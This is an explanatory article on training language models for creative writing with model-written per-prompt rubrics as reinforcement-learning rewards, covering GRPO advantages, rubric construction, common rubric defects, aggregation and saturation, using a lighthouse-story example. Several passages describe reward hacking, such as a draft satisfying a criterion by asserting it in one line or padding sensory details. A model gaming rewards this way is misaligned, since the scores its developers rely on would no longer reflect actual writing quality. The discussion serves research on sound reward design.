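# Model-written criteria for each prompt as a training reward for creative writing

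## What it means to reward a story with criteria the model wrote

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve how a language model writes. The model produces drafts, each draft gets a score, and training makes drafts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For stories and essays, scoring is the hard part. One approach is to have a model write a *rubric*, a list of criteria, for each writing prompt and then have a model score every draft against it. A rubric is *self-written* if it comes from the model in training or a frozen copy of it, with no human labels and no stronger model.

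The word "rubric" comes from educational measurement. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of rubrics with language models and defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria that an evaluator can check one at a time. It treats a holistic judgement, which gives only an overall verdict, as a precursor of the rubric rather than a proper case of one.

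### Why a story has no answer key

When a model is asked to multiply 17 by 23, a line of code can check whether its answer is 391. Computer programs are nearly as easy to check by running tests. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, an overview of the field, Wolfe credits this method with much of the recent progress in reasoning models, partly because a fixed rule is harder to exploit than a learned judge.

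A request for a story about a locksmith who has to open the house he grew up in has no single correct answer, since one good draft may end at the front door and another may begin there. Comparing a draft with a reference story doesn't help much either, because the draft can differ from it in every sentence and be just as good. Older automatic metrics, which count overlap with a reference text, track human preferences poorly for this reason, as Wolfe notes. Such requests are common. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), citing a study of how people use ChatGPT, reports that 56.4% of real use is open-ended work such as creative writing, advice and brainstorming.

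### Sample, score, update

Reinforcement learning requires a numerical score for each draft, but no explanation of why the draft is good. The model samples several drafts for a prompt, a grader scores each one, and an update changes the model's weights so that the words of higher-scoring drafts become more probable and the words of lower-scoring ones less so. The process then repeats with the next prompt.

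Much of the work on rubrics uses a version of this loop that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). An older method, PPO, trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how well the model ought to do. The critic is typically as large as the model in training, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and GRPO does without it. The average score of the drafts for the same prompt serves as the yardstick instead:

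advantage of a draft = (its score − the group's mean score) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose four drafts of the locksmith story score 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.14, so the advantages are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training pushes the model towards the 0.8 draft and away from the 0.4 draft, while the two 0.6 drafts have almost no effect. There is a limit on how far one update can go and a penalty for moving too far from a reference version of the model.

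So only differences within the group matter. Adding 0.2 to all four scores leaves the update unchanged. If all four drafts meet every criterion, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, even if the stories are mediocre. This is called saturation. Because each draft's advantage depends on the other drafts, people also run GRPO with many samples per prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) sample 16 answers per prompt in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Motwani and colleagues sample eight and use a variant that subtracts the mean without dividing by the spread.

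GRPO also gives every token in a draft the same advantage. If a story has a good opening and a bad ending, training makes both more likely or both less likely, because the score doesn't show which paragraph earned it.

### Who writes, who grades

The reward involves three roles. The rubric author writes the criteria, the writer produces the drafts, and the grader decides whether a draft meets each criterion. The score is usually the weighted share of criteria met. In their formal account, Shan and Shao (2026) call these roles the rubric generator, policy and evaluator, respectively (*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*).

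The writer is by definition the model in training. The other two roles are open, and researchers fill them very differently while describing their methods in much the same words:

- Gunjal and colleagues train a 7-billion-parameter writer on medical and science questions. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o write the criteria and gpt-4o-mini grades.
- Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, give both jobs to a frozen copy of the initial model.
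- Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, have the starting model invent the prompts, answer them, write the criteria and grade the answers. All of this happens before the first update, so in effect a frozen copy does it.
- Motwani and colleagues also grade with a frozen copy, but people specified their criteria by hand.
- *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a grader that is not frozen at all. For tasks that are hard to verify, its developers dropped the usual reward models, and the model in training does the grading and gets better at grading as part of the same training. They still needed a small set of human annotations.

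Shan and Shao add two systems, EvoLM and RLCER, whose self-proposed rubrics change as the writer changes. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, is at the other extreme because physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation.

| Who fills the role | As rubric author | As grader | Self-written rubric? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer itself, still in training | EvoLM and RLCER, as Shan and Shao classify them | *DeepSeek-V4* | Yes |
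| A frozen copy of the writer | Kwan and colleagues; Huang and colleagues | Kwan and colleagues; Huang and colleagues; Motwani and colleagues | Yes |
| A separate model of the same size | Possible | Possible; Gunjal and colleagues tried judges from 3 billion parameters up, outside training | No |
| A stronger model | Gunjal and colleagues | Gunjal and colleagues | No |
| A human | HealthBench's physicians; Motwani and colleagues | Too slow during training; useful for checking the result | No |

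The last column depends only on who wrote the rubric. The method of Motwani and colleagues does not count as self-written because the frozen copy grades against a human's list. The human row is nearly empty on the grading side because people would have to make too many comparisons. Eight drafts make 28 pairs to compare for one criterion and one prompt, and training runs through prompts for hundreds of steps.

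Self-written criteria can still draw on human prose, as source material rather than as labels. Kwan and colleagues' rubric author reads a Wikipedia document that the writer never sees. For creative writing tasks, Huang and colleagues' rubric author works from the abstract of a real book.

### What a per-prompt rubric replaces

For the locksmith story, a per-prompt rubric might contain "the reader can work out why he left without being told" and "the lock affects what happens". Neither would make sense for a story about a shipwreck. A fixed list can only include criteria that fit every story, such as whether the plot has a clear structure. Shan and Shao compare a fixed list to a Bayesian prior over what counts as good, set before anyone has seen the prompt, and a per-prompt rubric to the posterior afterwards. They intend this mostly as notation, and most systems write one list per prompt with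 no measure of uncertainty about it.

To build a reward model, developers collect many human choices between pairs of texts and train a network to predict them. The network gives each text a single score without a list of criteria, so nobody can tell from the score why one locksmith story beat another. Such models also tend to rely on superficial features like length and formatting. A judge with no criteria is simpler still. A language model reads the draft and gives it a score, such as 6 out of 10. Wolfe lists the known biases of such judges, including a preference for longer texts and for texts the judge itself produced.

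Gunjal and colleagues compared several of these on medical questions from HealthBench. A model trained with a judge that had no criteria scored 0.249. Giving the judge a per-prompt rubric and still asking for one overall rating raised the score to 0.311 or 0.319, depending on which model had written the rubric. When the judge instead checked criteria one by one, a fixed generic list gave 0.247 and per-prompt lists gave 0.256 and 0.298. Per-prompt rubrics scored higher under both methods, but the models that wrote them had been given a reference answer to each question, and training with a judge that had the reference answer and no rubric gave 0.316. A good part of the benefit may therefore come from the reference answer rather than the rubric, and a story has no such answer.

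A fixed list isn't always worse than criteria written for each prompt. Motwani and colleagues, also using HealthBench, improved their model by 14.6% with 13 general criteria and by 13.5% with the benchmark's own criteria for each conversation. The training also differed in other ways (they compared answers in pairs and added criteria gradually), so the difference in results may not be due to the lists alone.

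### Recognising a better story than one can write

The hope that a model can learn from its own opinion rests on the *generation–verification gap*, the extent to which a model is better at picking good texts than at producing them. Similarly, many people who could never write a good novel can tell a good one from a bad one.

Motwani and colleagues define the gap for fiction as V(N) − G, where G is the average quality of a single draft and V(N) is the average quality of the draft the model picks from N of its own. They count a gap as present if this difference is above zero for some N. If single drafts average 5 out of 10 and the model's picks average 6, the gap is one point. Random picking gives a difference of zero, and a model that judges poorly could have a negative one. They expect a positive gap because writing requires searching an enormous space of possible stories, whereas judging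 only requires ranking finished ones.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give a more general version and show how it leads to learning. They weight a model's outputs by its own scores and measure how much the average quality rises, which they call the gap. Self-improvement requires outputs that vary in quality, scores that carry information about which are better, and an update that faithfully reproduces the reweighted outputs. One round of training improves the model by at least the gap minus whatever the update loses. If every draft of the locksmith story is equally flat, the first condition fails, and even accurate scores won't improve the model.

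Their experiments also give reasons for caution. The smallest models they tried had no gap on maths problems under nearly every scoring method, even though they got some answers right. During repeated self-training, the gap fell to zero within a handful of rounds and the outputs became less varied. None of these experiments tested fiction, where the gap might last longer or might never exist.

Fiction has a further problem because someone has to decide what counts as quality, whereas in maths it is correctness. Motwani and colleagues use the judgments of a stronger model, GPT-5.2, so the gap they report for two small Qwen models depends on those judgments. The result is still informative, but a human editor's judgments might produce a different gap.

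Reward hacking occurs when the measured reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. For example, a story about a locksmith might meet the criterion "the lock affects what happens" just by stating in its last line that the lock had changed everything. The risk grows as training continues, because training reinforces drafts that the grader scores highly, whether the drafts are good or the grader is mistaken. When Motwani and colleagues used the same rubric throughout training, the training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the win rate against the untrained model did not consistently improve.

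### From checklists to self-written rubrics

Model-written criteria were first used to test models. According to Chen and colleagues, evaluators mostly relied on overall verdicts until about 2023, after which benchmarks began to specify separate dimensions of quality. *WritingBench* (2025) made the criteria specific to each writing task. Language models write five criteria per task, and a critic model fine-tuned for scoring evaluates the text.

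The same year, papers began using the lists in training. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compared checklist feedback with existing reward models. It also compared it with the same judge given a nearly identical instruction but no checklist, which isolates the checklist's effect. *Rubrics as Rewards* used per-prompt rubrics in GRPO training for medicine and science. *DR Tulu* (2025) used rubrics that evolve during training for deep research, where a model searches the web and writes a long cited answer.

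Huang and colleagues complain that earlier methods all needed humans or strong models to write the rubrics or to grade. Their paper appeared in April 2026 and Kwan and colleagues' in May, and both groups claim to be the first to bring this sort of self-play to open-ended tasks. Both tested creative writing. Huang and colleagues' method raised scores by 2.0 and 2.8 points out of 100 on two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, but the standard errors were as large as 1.6 points, so I would not rely on those numbers. Kwan and colleagues' method raised scores by 3.5 to 5.4 points on three models, although writing was only one of four kinds of task in training. Language models did the scoring in both studies, and their reliability as judges of writing is itself in question.

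Three questions are still open. Does a model learn anything from its own criteria that it would not learn from its plain verdict? How does a writer learn to satisfy the criteria without writing well? And when one model writes both the criteria and the stories, do the criteria stay stable? Shan and Shao warn that updating the two together risks feedback loops and drift, in which the standard changes during training for reasons unrelated to the quality of the stories.

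## How a model writes criteria for one writing prompt

The model that writes the criteria always gets the writing prompt, and some developers also give it drafts, outside documents or existing criteria. The choice of input matters a good deal for fiction because a short prompt leaves nearly everything open, and the model has to make up whatever the input doesn't specify.

### Four criteria for a lighthouse story

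Suppose a user asks for a story of at most 1,000 words in which a lighthouse keeper receives a letter meant for her predecessor. Here are four criteria, made up for illustration, of the sort a model might write:

| Criterion | Weight | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The letter changes a decision the keeper makes | 3 | A matter of taste, invented by the rubric author |
| The story has at least three sensory details of the sea or the lamp | 2 | A count of features |
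| The ending reveals who sent the letter | 2 | A matter of taste, invented by the rubric author |
| The story keeps to the length limit | 1 | A constraint from the prompt |

Only the length limit comes from the user, and the other criteria carry 7 of the 8 points. Adding criteria is acceptable in itself, because someone who asks for a story wants more than a word count, and the rubric has to include guesses about what else they want. Requiring the letter to change a decision is a decent guess, because a letter that changes nothing hardly needs to be in the story. Counting sensory details is a crude substitute for judging whether the place feels real.

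The ending criterion does more harm. In one possible draft, the letter is signed only "E." and complains that the keeper's predecessor never said sorry. The old logbook mentions two people who could have written it, the predecessor's wife, Edith, and Ewan, whose brother drowned on a night when the lamp was out. The keeper had meant to return the letter, but she writes "I am sorry" in her predecessor's name and sends the reply off on the supply boat, and the story ends there. The apology is a small kindness if E. is Edith but a confession if E. is Ewan, and the ending works because the keeper doesn't know which she has sent.

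This draft can score at most 6 out of 8, however good its prose is. A dull draft that ends with "The letter was from his wife, Edith" can score 8, in which case training would favour it.

Asking for an answer might improve a weak writer's average draft, because most of that writer's unresolved endings are probably unfinished rather than ambiguous. But this defence of the criterion gets weaker as the writer gets better, and the rubric doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of ending.

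### The prompt alone

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, give a full recipe for writing criteria from nothing but the prompt. They use it as the baseline that their own method has to beat. The model goes through three steps and outputs only the result of the last:

1. It parses the task: what type it is, what form the output should take, and which constraints the prompt states.
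2. It sketches what a strong answer needs to cover and lists the likeliest failures.
3. It writes 4 to 7 criteria, each phrased as a question that a grader can check independently of the others.

The model must base each criterion on a stated or inferred requirement or a likely failure. It must not reward length, polished formatting or stylistic flourish unless the prompt asks for them, and on objective tasks it must not reveal a guessed answer. It also adds a one-sentence note on the expected form of the answer.

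Most of this carries over to stories, but the sketch is a problem. When a task has one right answer, a sketch of a strong answer describes that answer, but for the lighthouse prompt it describes one of thousands of possible stories, and the criteria can easily inherit its plot. A rubric author whose sketch builds up to the sender's identity will tend to list "the sender remains a mystery" as a failure, then write a criterion for the ending based on it. The rules allow this because the ban on guessed answers covers only objective tasks, even though a preferred ending is much the same as a guessed answer.

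The rule about stylistic flourish also works badly for fiction. It makes sense for ordinary questions, where polish can hide a poor answer, but much of a story's quality is in its sentences. The lighthouse prompt doesn't mention style, so a rubric author that follows the rule strictly will write no criteria for the prose.

Sun and colleagues argue that a useful criterion has to separate two answers that are close in quality, but a model that sees only the prompt describes a good answer in general terms, such as clarity and completeness. Those criteria would do little to separate competent lighthouse drafts, since nearly all of them are clear and complete.

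Lack of input can't fully explain this, though, because people do better with the same input. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), annotators wrote criteria from the instruction alone. Each rubric has 2 to 10 yes-or-no items with one constraint per item, and annotators could include unstated requirements that follow from the task. A walking tour for elderly people, for instance, needs rest breaks and accessible routes. Two annotators worked independently, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Judges were far more accurate with these rubrics than with model-written ones. However, the tasks were chat, instruction following, science, coding and safety, and the reviewer removed subjective items, which for a story would include much of what a reader cares about.

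*WritingBench* is more relevant to creative writing, since 242 of its 1,239 prompts are in literature and the arts. Each prompt has five criteria, and each criterion has a short name, a description of what to look at, and a description of different levels of quality. The evaluator scores each criterion out of 10 and gives a reason, and the final score is the unweighted average of the five. The choice of five follows common practice in other benchmarks. A ten-point scale suits vividness better than a yes-or-no question, since a story can be vivid only in places.

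The paper argues against a fixed list because such a list misses what is specific to a field, can't cover a prompt's own requirements for style, format and length, and can't show whether the writer used the material supplied with the prompt. These reasons are strongest for long, detailed prompts. The literature and arts prompts in the benchmark average 1,133 tokens, but the lighthouse prompt is one sentence, so a model writing criteria for it has to invent most of them.

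### The prompt and sampled drafts

Drafts show the model writing the criteria what the model being trained actually does. In *DR Tulu*, a deep research system whose rubrics change during training, GPT-4.1 receives the question, all the sampled answers and the existing criteria at each training step. It is instructed to sort the answers by quality, identify what separates the better ones from the worse, check whether existing criteria already cover it, and keep only the criteria that best separate the answers.

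The model is instructed to write one to five new criteria, and should return an empty list rather than a redundant one. Criteria can be positive or negative. A negative criterion must name a mistake the answer makes, not something good it lacks, and the model may not write a mirror pair, such as "explains clearly" and "fails to explain clearly". A program then scores all the answers, deletes any new criterion on which every answer scores the same, and keeps the new criteria with the widest spread of scores.

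A small experiment shows why negative criteria are useful. The developers trained a model repeatedly on one request, for a survey paper about a search technique, and some of its answers began to contain Python code. Nobody would have thought to forbid code based on the request alone. Once the rubric author was given the answers, it wrote criteria against irrelevant code, and the code became rarer. A run with a single fixed criterion had no such correction. In the lighthouse story, a similar problem might be a last paragraph that explains the theme, which is hard to foresee from the prompt but obvious after a few drafts.

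Of the four lighthouse criteria, the same procedure would delete the length limit if every draft kept to it, and probably the sensory details too, because three mentions of salt and lamplight are easy to fit in. It would keep the ending criterion as long as some drafts name the sender and others don't, though a criterion can separate drafts well without being a good one.

The method has two further weaknesses for fiction. First, the rubric author ranks the drafts by quality before it writes any criteria, so the criteria justify a ranking it has already made. If that ranking favors tidy endings, the rubric author will write plausible criteria that reward them. Second, the method misses faults that all the drafts share. If all eight lighthouse stories end with the keeper gazing at the horizon, a criterion against that ending will give them all the same score, and the method will drop it. *DR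 Tulu* trains for research answers, where a retrieved document can settle at least some disagreements about quality, and does not test the method on stories.

Sun and colleagues show a model two answers, tell it which one was preferred, and have it write 2 to 6 criteria that the preferred answer satisfies more fully. When they instead asked the usual question of what makes a good response, their judge's accuracy fell by about nine points. But the preferences came from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human choices. A model writing its own rubric without human labels has to guess which draft is better, which is hard to do for fiction.

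In *Rubricon* (2026), a model writes a deliberately weak response that satisfies the current rubric. A reviewer who hasn't seen the rubric lists the response's flaws, and the rubric author, who also sees the response, turns the valid complaints into new criteria. The weak lighthouse draft would mention salt, foghorn and lamp oil, have the keeper stay on because of the letter, and name the sender in the last line. A reviewer might object that the keeper never behaves like a person who lives alone, which is a better starting point for a criterion than anything in the prompt. The instruction also tells the rubric author to leave out complaints that apply only to this one draft.

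### The prompt and outside text

Before training starts, *DR Tulu* runs a web search on each question and gives the results to the model that writes the criteria. *DR Tulu* calls a criterion assertive if it specifies what the answer should contain ("mentions benchmarks A and B") rather than just naming a topic ("discusses benchmarks"). When a model wrote criteria from memory, 22% were assertive, compared with 56% when it had search results. The facts in the criteria were also slightly more often correct with search results.

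They reason that the rubric author should have information the writer lacks, because that helps it judge writing it could not have produced. This deliberately creates the generation–verification gap. The Wikipedia documents that Kwan and colleagues give their rubric author serve the same purpose.

Outside text can supply facts about the world for a story, but not facts about the story itself, which don't exist until someone writes it. A rubric author with a history of lighthouses could require that the keeper wind the clockwork that turns the lens, and could catch a draft with electric light in 1850. But even the clockwork criterion would penalise a story set in 1990. Concrete criteria for a research task are usually based on facts, whereas a concrete criterion about a plot, such as the ending criterion, is based on only one of the possible plots. The abstracts of real books that Huang, Chou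 and colleagues use in their bootstrapping method carry a similar risk, since an abstract records what one novelist chose to do.

Studies of this approach usually measure success by comparing the model's criteria with a human list, which causes problems. *RubricRAG* (2026), which retrieves domain knowledge for the rubric author, counts the reference criteria that the model missed, the pairs of criteria that are too similar, and the "hallucinations", meaning criteria that match nothing in the reference. Zhang and colleagues use "hallucination" in the same way. In medicine, a criterion that no expert listed may well be a mistake, but two good editors could write quite different lists for the lighthouse story, and any criterion that appeared in only one list would count as a hallucination when compared with the other.

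### Workflows and banks of criteria

Some developers don't have a model write a whole new list for each prompt. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, built a system called Rubicon (unrelated to *Rubricon*) with more than 10,000 rubrics. Human experts wrote some, models wrote others, and the rest came from people and models revising each other's work. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the latter was also the model they trained. Each rubric covers a whole dataset, a type of task or a single prompt.

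They report that there is "no silver bullet for rubric construction". Using a single rubric risks exploitation, and adding rubrics indiscriminately brings only marginal gains, whether people or models write them. They tested each set of rubrics before using it in training. The lesson is plausible, but the numbers they give compare types of task instead. Training only on creativity and empathy rubrics lowered scores on two tests of following exact instructions by about 6 points each. Training only on instruction-following rubrics lowered the score on a test of emotional intelligence by 2.2 points. They call this a seesaw and deal with it by training on constraints first and creative work later. The lighthouse rubric mixes both kinds of criteria in one list, at a smaller scale.

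For creativity, experts first decided which qualities mattered, then picked examples from a large collection of texts, and a model generated prompts to match. This reverses the usual order, in which the criteria are written to fit the prompt. One of the resulting rubrics, for a style called Plain Narrative, rewards short plain sentences, concrete physical detail and restrained emotion, and penalizes anything artificial. A rubric author starting from the lighthouse prompt would be unlikely to write such specific criteria for prose.

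Whether the grader can apply it is less clear. The paper's sample of the trained style is an unrestrained account of a mountain hike, in which the narrator's body is "a symphony of ache" and the valley a mosaic of emerald forests. The trained model gained 4.1 points on a creative writing benchmark and 4.5 on *WritingBench*, but the training used so many kinds of rubric that nobody can say which of them helped.

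Sun and colleagues keep a bank of 1,024 criteria, averaging 15 words each, which they collected from preference pairs. A small network reads the prompt and picks six, and a model can reword them to fit. These criteria have already separated good answers from bad ones on other prompts, while newly written criteria haven't been tested this way. But the bank has no criteria about the details of a particular prompt, such as a letter or a lighthouse, and over a third of it covers general qualities like accuracy and conciseness.

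In one of their cases, a request for a light novel, the human-written rubric scored two answers differently based on whether one of them named a particular breakfast item. The bank's general criteria gave the higher score to the more coherent story, which people had also preferred. In another case, a request to polish a personal statement, the bank scored a tidy list of suggestions above the polished text because it had no criterion for whether the answer did what the user asked. A neat outline of the lighthouse story could outscore the story itself for the same reason. Both the bank and the human rubrics got another 42 pairs wrong, and Sun and colleagues attributed 18 of these to taste that no checkable criterion could capture.

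### Common defects

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists nine ways a rubric can fail. Three experts criticised 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models, and revised the categories over four rounds until no new ones emerged. The rubrics came from work on instruction following, research and general training data, so the lighthouse examples below are only illustrations.

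| Defect | What it means | In a lighthouse rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | A vague term with nothing to anchor it | "The story is engaging" |
| Ungrounded | A factual check with nothing to check against | "The details of lighthouse work are accurate" |
| Non-atomic | Several demands in one item, with no partial credit | "The prose is vivid, restrained and free of cliché" |
| Missing | No item covers something the prompt requires | Nothing checks that the letter was meant for the predecessor |
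| Rigid | A narrower demand than the prompt makes or implies | "The ending reveals who sent the letter" |
| Redundant | Two items reward the same thing | "The sea is vivid", next to the count of sensory details |
| Hackable | Padding is enough for full marks | "At least three sensory details" |
| Misaligned | An item rewards a different task | "The reader learns how a lighthouse works" |
| Misweighted | Minor items outweigh the main one | Five points for sensory details, one for the letter |

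The four lighthouse criteria have at least three of these defects. The ending criterion is rigid, and the sensory count is hackable. The criteria also omit the mistaken delivery, which is the whole premise, so a story about a letter addressed to the keeper herself could get full marks. The weights are debatable too, since a 3,000-word draft would lose only one point in eight. *RubricArmor* (2026) singles out two defects that let bad answers through: essential criteria that the model leaves out and criteria stated too loosely to catch an error.

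In fiction, fixing one defect in a criterion often causes another. "The sense of place is strong" is subjective. Requiring three sensory details instead would fix that, but any writer could meet the requirement by padding. Naming the details, such as the smell of lamp oil, prevents the padding but makes the criterion rigid. Aich and colleagues also accept examples of what does and doesn't qualify as a way to anchor a criterion, and for stories that looks more promising than a number. A rubric author could quote two sentences about the sea, one that only mentions it and one in which the keeper notices something a visitor wouldn't. None of the recipes above requires such examples, though *WritingBench*'s descriptions of quality levels are close.

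Rubrics written by people can also be defective. Of 48 expert-written rubrics for professional and computing tasks, 10 gave more weight to criteria judged less essential. But the judge was GPT-5.5, playing a panel of five expert personas, so the finding shows only that people and a model disagreed about importance.

Models also have trouble spotting defects. Aich and colleagues introduced known defects into sound rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the defect, or to answer "none" for rubrics left unchanged. It was right 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the sound rubrics as sound. It never identified an ungrounded criterion in 60 attempts. Having a model proofread a rubric before training takes little compute, but at these error rates it would miss many bad criteria and change many good ones unnecessarily.

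Criteria also depend on which model writes them. GER-Eval, a study cited by Chen and colleagues, found that one model's rubrics are consistent with each other but differ considerably from those of other models. If that holds for fiction, having a different model write the rubric could change whether the lighthouse story has to name its sender, even though the user's request is the same.

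## How the criteria become a training reward

GRPO needs a single number for each draft, but a rubric produces a verdict on every criterion. Developers usually combine the verdicts with a weighted average:

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

R is the reward for the draft, wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is the grader's mark on that criterion, from 0 (not met) to 1 (fully met). The fraction divides the points the draft earned by the points available, so the maximum reward is the same whether a prompt has seven criteria or 20.

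Gunjal and colleagues used this formula in medicine and science. Each criterion in their rubrics is labelled essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall (0.8). Pitfalls are common mistakes, phrased so that a draft earns the points by avoiding them. They point out that ordinary training on maths answers uses the same formula with one criterion, whether the answer is correct.

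*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) gives every criterion the same weight, so the score is the fraction of criteria passed. On the lighthouse rubric, a story in which the letter changes the keeper's decision but the sender stays unknown would then tie with a story that names the sender but in which the letter changes nothing. The weights of 3 and 2 give these stories different scores.

### Yes-or-no and graded marks

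With yes-or-no marks, sₖ can only be 0 or 1. This makes the grader's decision easier, but the scores are coarse. A lighthouse story can receive only nine different scores if the weights are 3, 2, 2 and 1, and only five if the weights are equal.

Graded marks allow partial credit. *RULER* (2026), a method for training models to draw vector images from instructions, has the grader score each criterion anywhere from 0 to 1. Drafts then tend to do better on some criteria than on others, and GRPO can use those differences in training. Partial credit also suits stories, where a letter meant to change a character's mind might unsettle her without quite changing it.

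The problem with graded scores is that 0.6 has to mean the same thing for every draft. *RARE* (2026), a method for open-ended writing tasks, addresses this by having the rubric author describe every whole-number score on a criterion, from the maximum down to zero. Gunjal and colleagues used only yes-or-no marks, though their formula would also work with graded ones.

### One score for the whole list

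Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted average *explicit aggregation*. They also tried *implicit aggregation*, in which the grader reads the draft with all the criteria, balances the criteria itself, and returns one rating from 1 to 10. The training code then rescales the rating to between 0 and 1.

Implicit aggregation did better than explicit aggregation with both sets of per-prompt rubrics, on HealthBench (scores in the first section) and on GPQA Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test. With rubrics from GPT-4o, the model scored 36.6% on GPQA Diamond under implicit aggregation and 30.3% under explicit aggregation, no better than the untrained model. With rubrics from o3-mini, it scored 38.6% and 33.3%, but results varied by 4 or 5 points between runs, so that gap is less certain. Training with a judge that had no rubric gave 34.1%, higher than either explicit result.

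The paper attributes the advantage of overall grading to the grader's ability to adjust the balance of criteria for each question, which fixed weights can't do. This may be right, but the grader also gives a ten-point rating, while the fixed weights are applied to yes-or-no marks. Part of the advantage could come from the finer scale of the overall rating.

They also found that weights hardly mattered. A model scored 0.376 on HealthBench when trained without rubric weights and 0.372 with them. But this training used implicit aggregation, where a weight is only text that the grader may ignore. In the explicit formula a weight changes the reward directly, so the result is weak evidence about how carefully to set weights there.

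Implicit aggregation is attractive for fiction because a grader that reads the whole list could decide that the keeper's ambiguous apology makes a better ending than a named sender would, and rate the story highly anyway. But a rating of 9 doesn't show which criteria the story met, and the grader could also overlook a criterion that mattered. Gunjal and colleagues tested neither method on stories.

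### Four stories, four advantages

Suppose the writer produces four lighthouse stories and the grader gives yes-or-no marks. The weights are in brackets.

| Story | Letter changes a decision (3) | Three sensory details (2) | Ending names the sender (2) | Within the length limit (1) | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.0 | +1.39 |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 0.75 | +0.28 |
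| C | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.625 | −0.28 |
| D | No | Yes | No | Yes | 0.375 | −1.39 |

Story B, for example, earns 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 points out of 8, or 0.75. The four scores have a mean of 0.6875 and a standard deviation of about 0.225, which give the advantages in the last column.

If story A is the dull one that names Edith and story B is the apology draft, training pushes the model about five times as hard towards A as towards B.

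All four stories have the sensory details and keep to the length limit, so those two criteria add 0.375 to every score, which subtracting the mean removes. If the rubric author deleted both criteria, the scores would become 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, but the advantages would stay the same because the method also divides by the standard deviation. In the variant that Motwani and colleagues use, which only subtracts the mean, criteria that every story meets weaken the update by shrinking the gap between A and D from 1.0 to 0.625.

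### When every story passes

After some training, all four stories may meet every criterion and score 1.0. The group is then saturated, and every advantage is zero even if the stories still have flat dialogue or predictable endings.

Four stories that each score 0.375, or any other identical score, also produce no update. A training run with a high average reward may therefore be doing well or may have stopped learning, so *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) monitors the spread of scores within each group instead of the average score. It counts the groups in which every draft has the same score and measures the typical standard deviation in the remaining groups.

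Nearly saturated groups cause a different problem. Suppose three stories score 1.0 and the fourth scores 0.875 because it runs slightly over the length limit. The standard deviation is small, so dividing by it magnifies the difference. The long story gets an advantage of −1.73, a heavier penalty than story D received for missing two much more important criteria. The penalty would be the same if the grader had miscounted the words.

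*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found that GRPO could use only about 9% to 20% of the variation in rubric scores on medical and science questions, with larger shares for larger groups of answers. This is the variation between answers to the same question. The rest is between questions, since nearly every answer to some questions scores higher, and GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group's mean score. A reward based on item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised tests, raised the usable share by a factor of 1.2 to 2.2. There is no equivalent measurement for stories here, and the share could be quite different.

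Developers can also change the criteria. When every draft gets full marks on a criterion, *RARE* has a model compare the drafts, find a real difference in quality and rewrite the criterion to measure it. The new version keeps the old maximum score and must not mention plot details from a particular draft. For the lighthouse prompt, the model might replace the length limit with a criterion about whether the keeper's dialogue sounds like speech, if the drafts differ in that way.

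### Rewarding wins within the group

Another option is to compare the drafts with each other. A *pairwise reward* is a win rate within the group. Motwani and colleagues compute it for one criterion at a time:

Rᵢ = (number of other drafts that draft i beats) / (G − 1)

G is the number of drafts in the group. For the four saturated stories, the grader compares each pair and picks the story in which the letter matters more. If the stories win three, two, one and zero comparisons, their rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. These differences give the writer something to learn from again, even though all four stories get the same yes-or-no mark.

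Each comparison has one winner, so the average reward in a group is always one half, however much the writer improves. The four stories can't all tie, because each is in three comparisons and would have to win one and a half of them. The same is true of any group with an even number of stories, as long as there is a single criterion and the grader must pick a winner. In such groups, a pairwise reward always produces an update. If the stories are nearly identical, though, the grader's choices are close to random and the writer learns from noise.

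Motwani and colleagues argue that relative rewards are also harder to exploit, because a draft has to beat other drafts by the same writer, and these improve as training goes on. This is a reasonable argument for criteria that a draft can fully satisfy. But their judge is a frozen copy of the initial model, so its preferences don't change. If it favors long descriptions of the sea, the story with the longest description can keep winning throughout training. Their method got better results than absolute scores did, but it also added criteria gradually, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to pairwise comparison.

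A constant average also means the reward can't show whether the writing is improving. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which applies such rewards to coding agents, points out that pairwise comparisons and rankings of a whole group both lack an absolute scale of quality. The best of four bad lighthouse stories gets the same reward as the best of four good ones. Someone has to check progress separately, for example by comparing new stories with stories from the untrained model.

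The other drawback is the amount of computing required. A group of G drafts contains G(G − 1)/2 pairs, so four drafts need six comparisons and 16 drafts need 120. Comparing 16 drafts on four criteria separately would take 480 comparisons for one prompt. Sun and colleagues reduce the number of calls to the grader by putting the whole rubric into each comparison. In one call, the grader marks both drafts on every criterion, decides which is better on each, and picks an overall winner.

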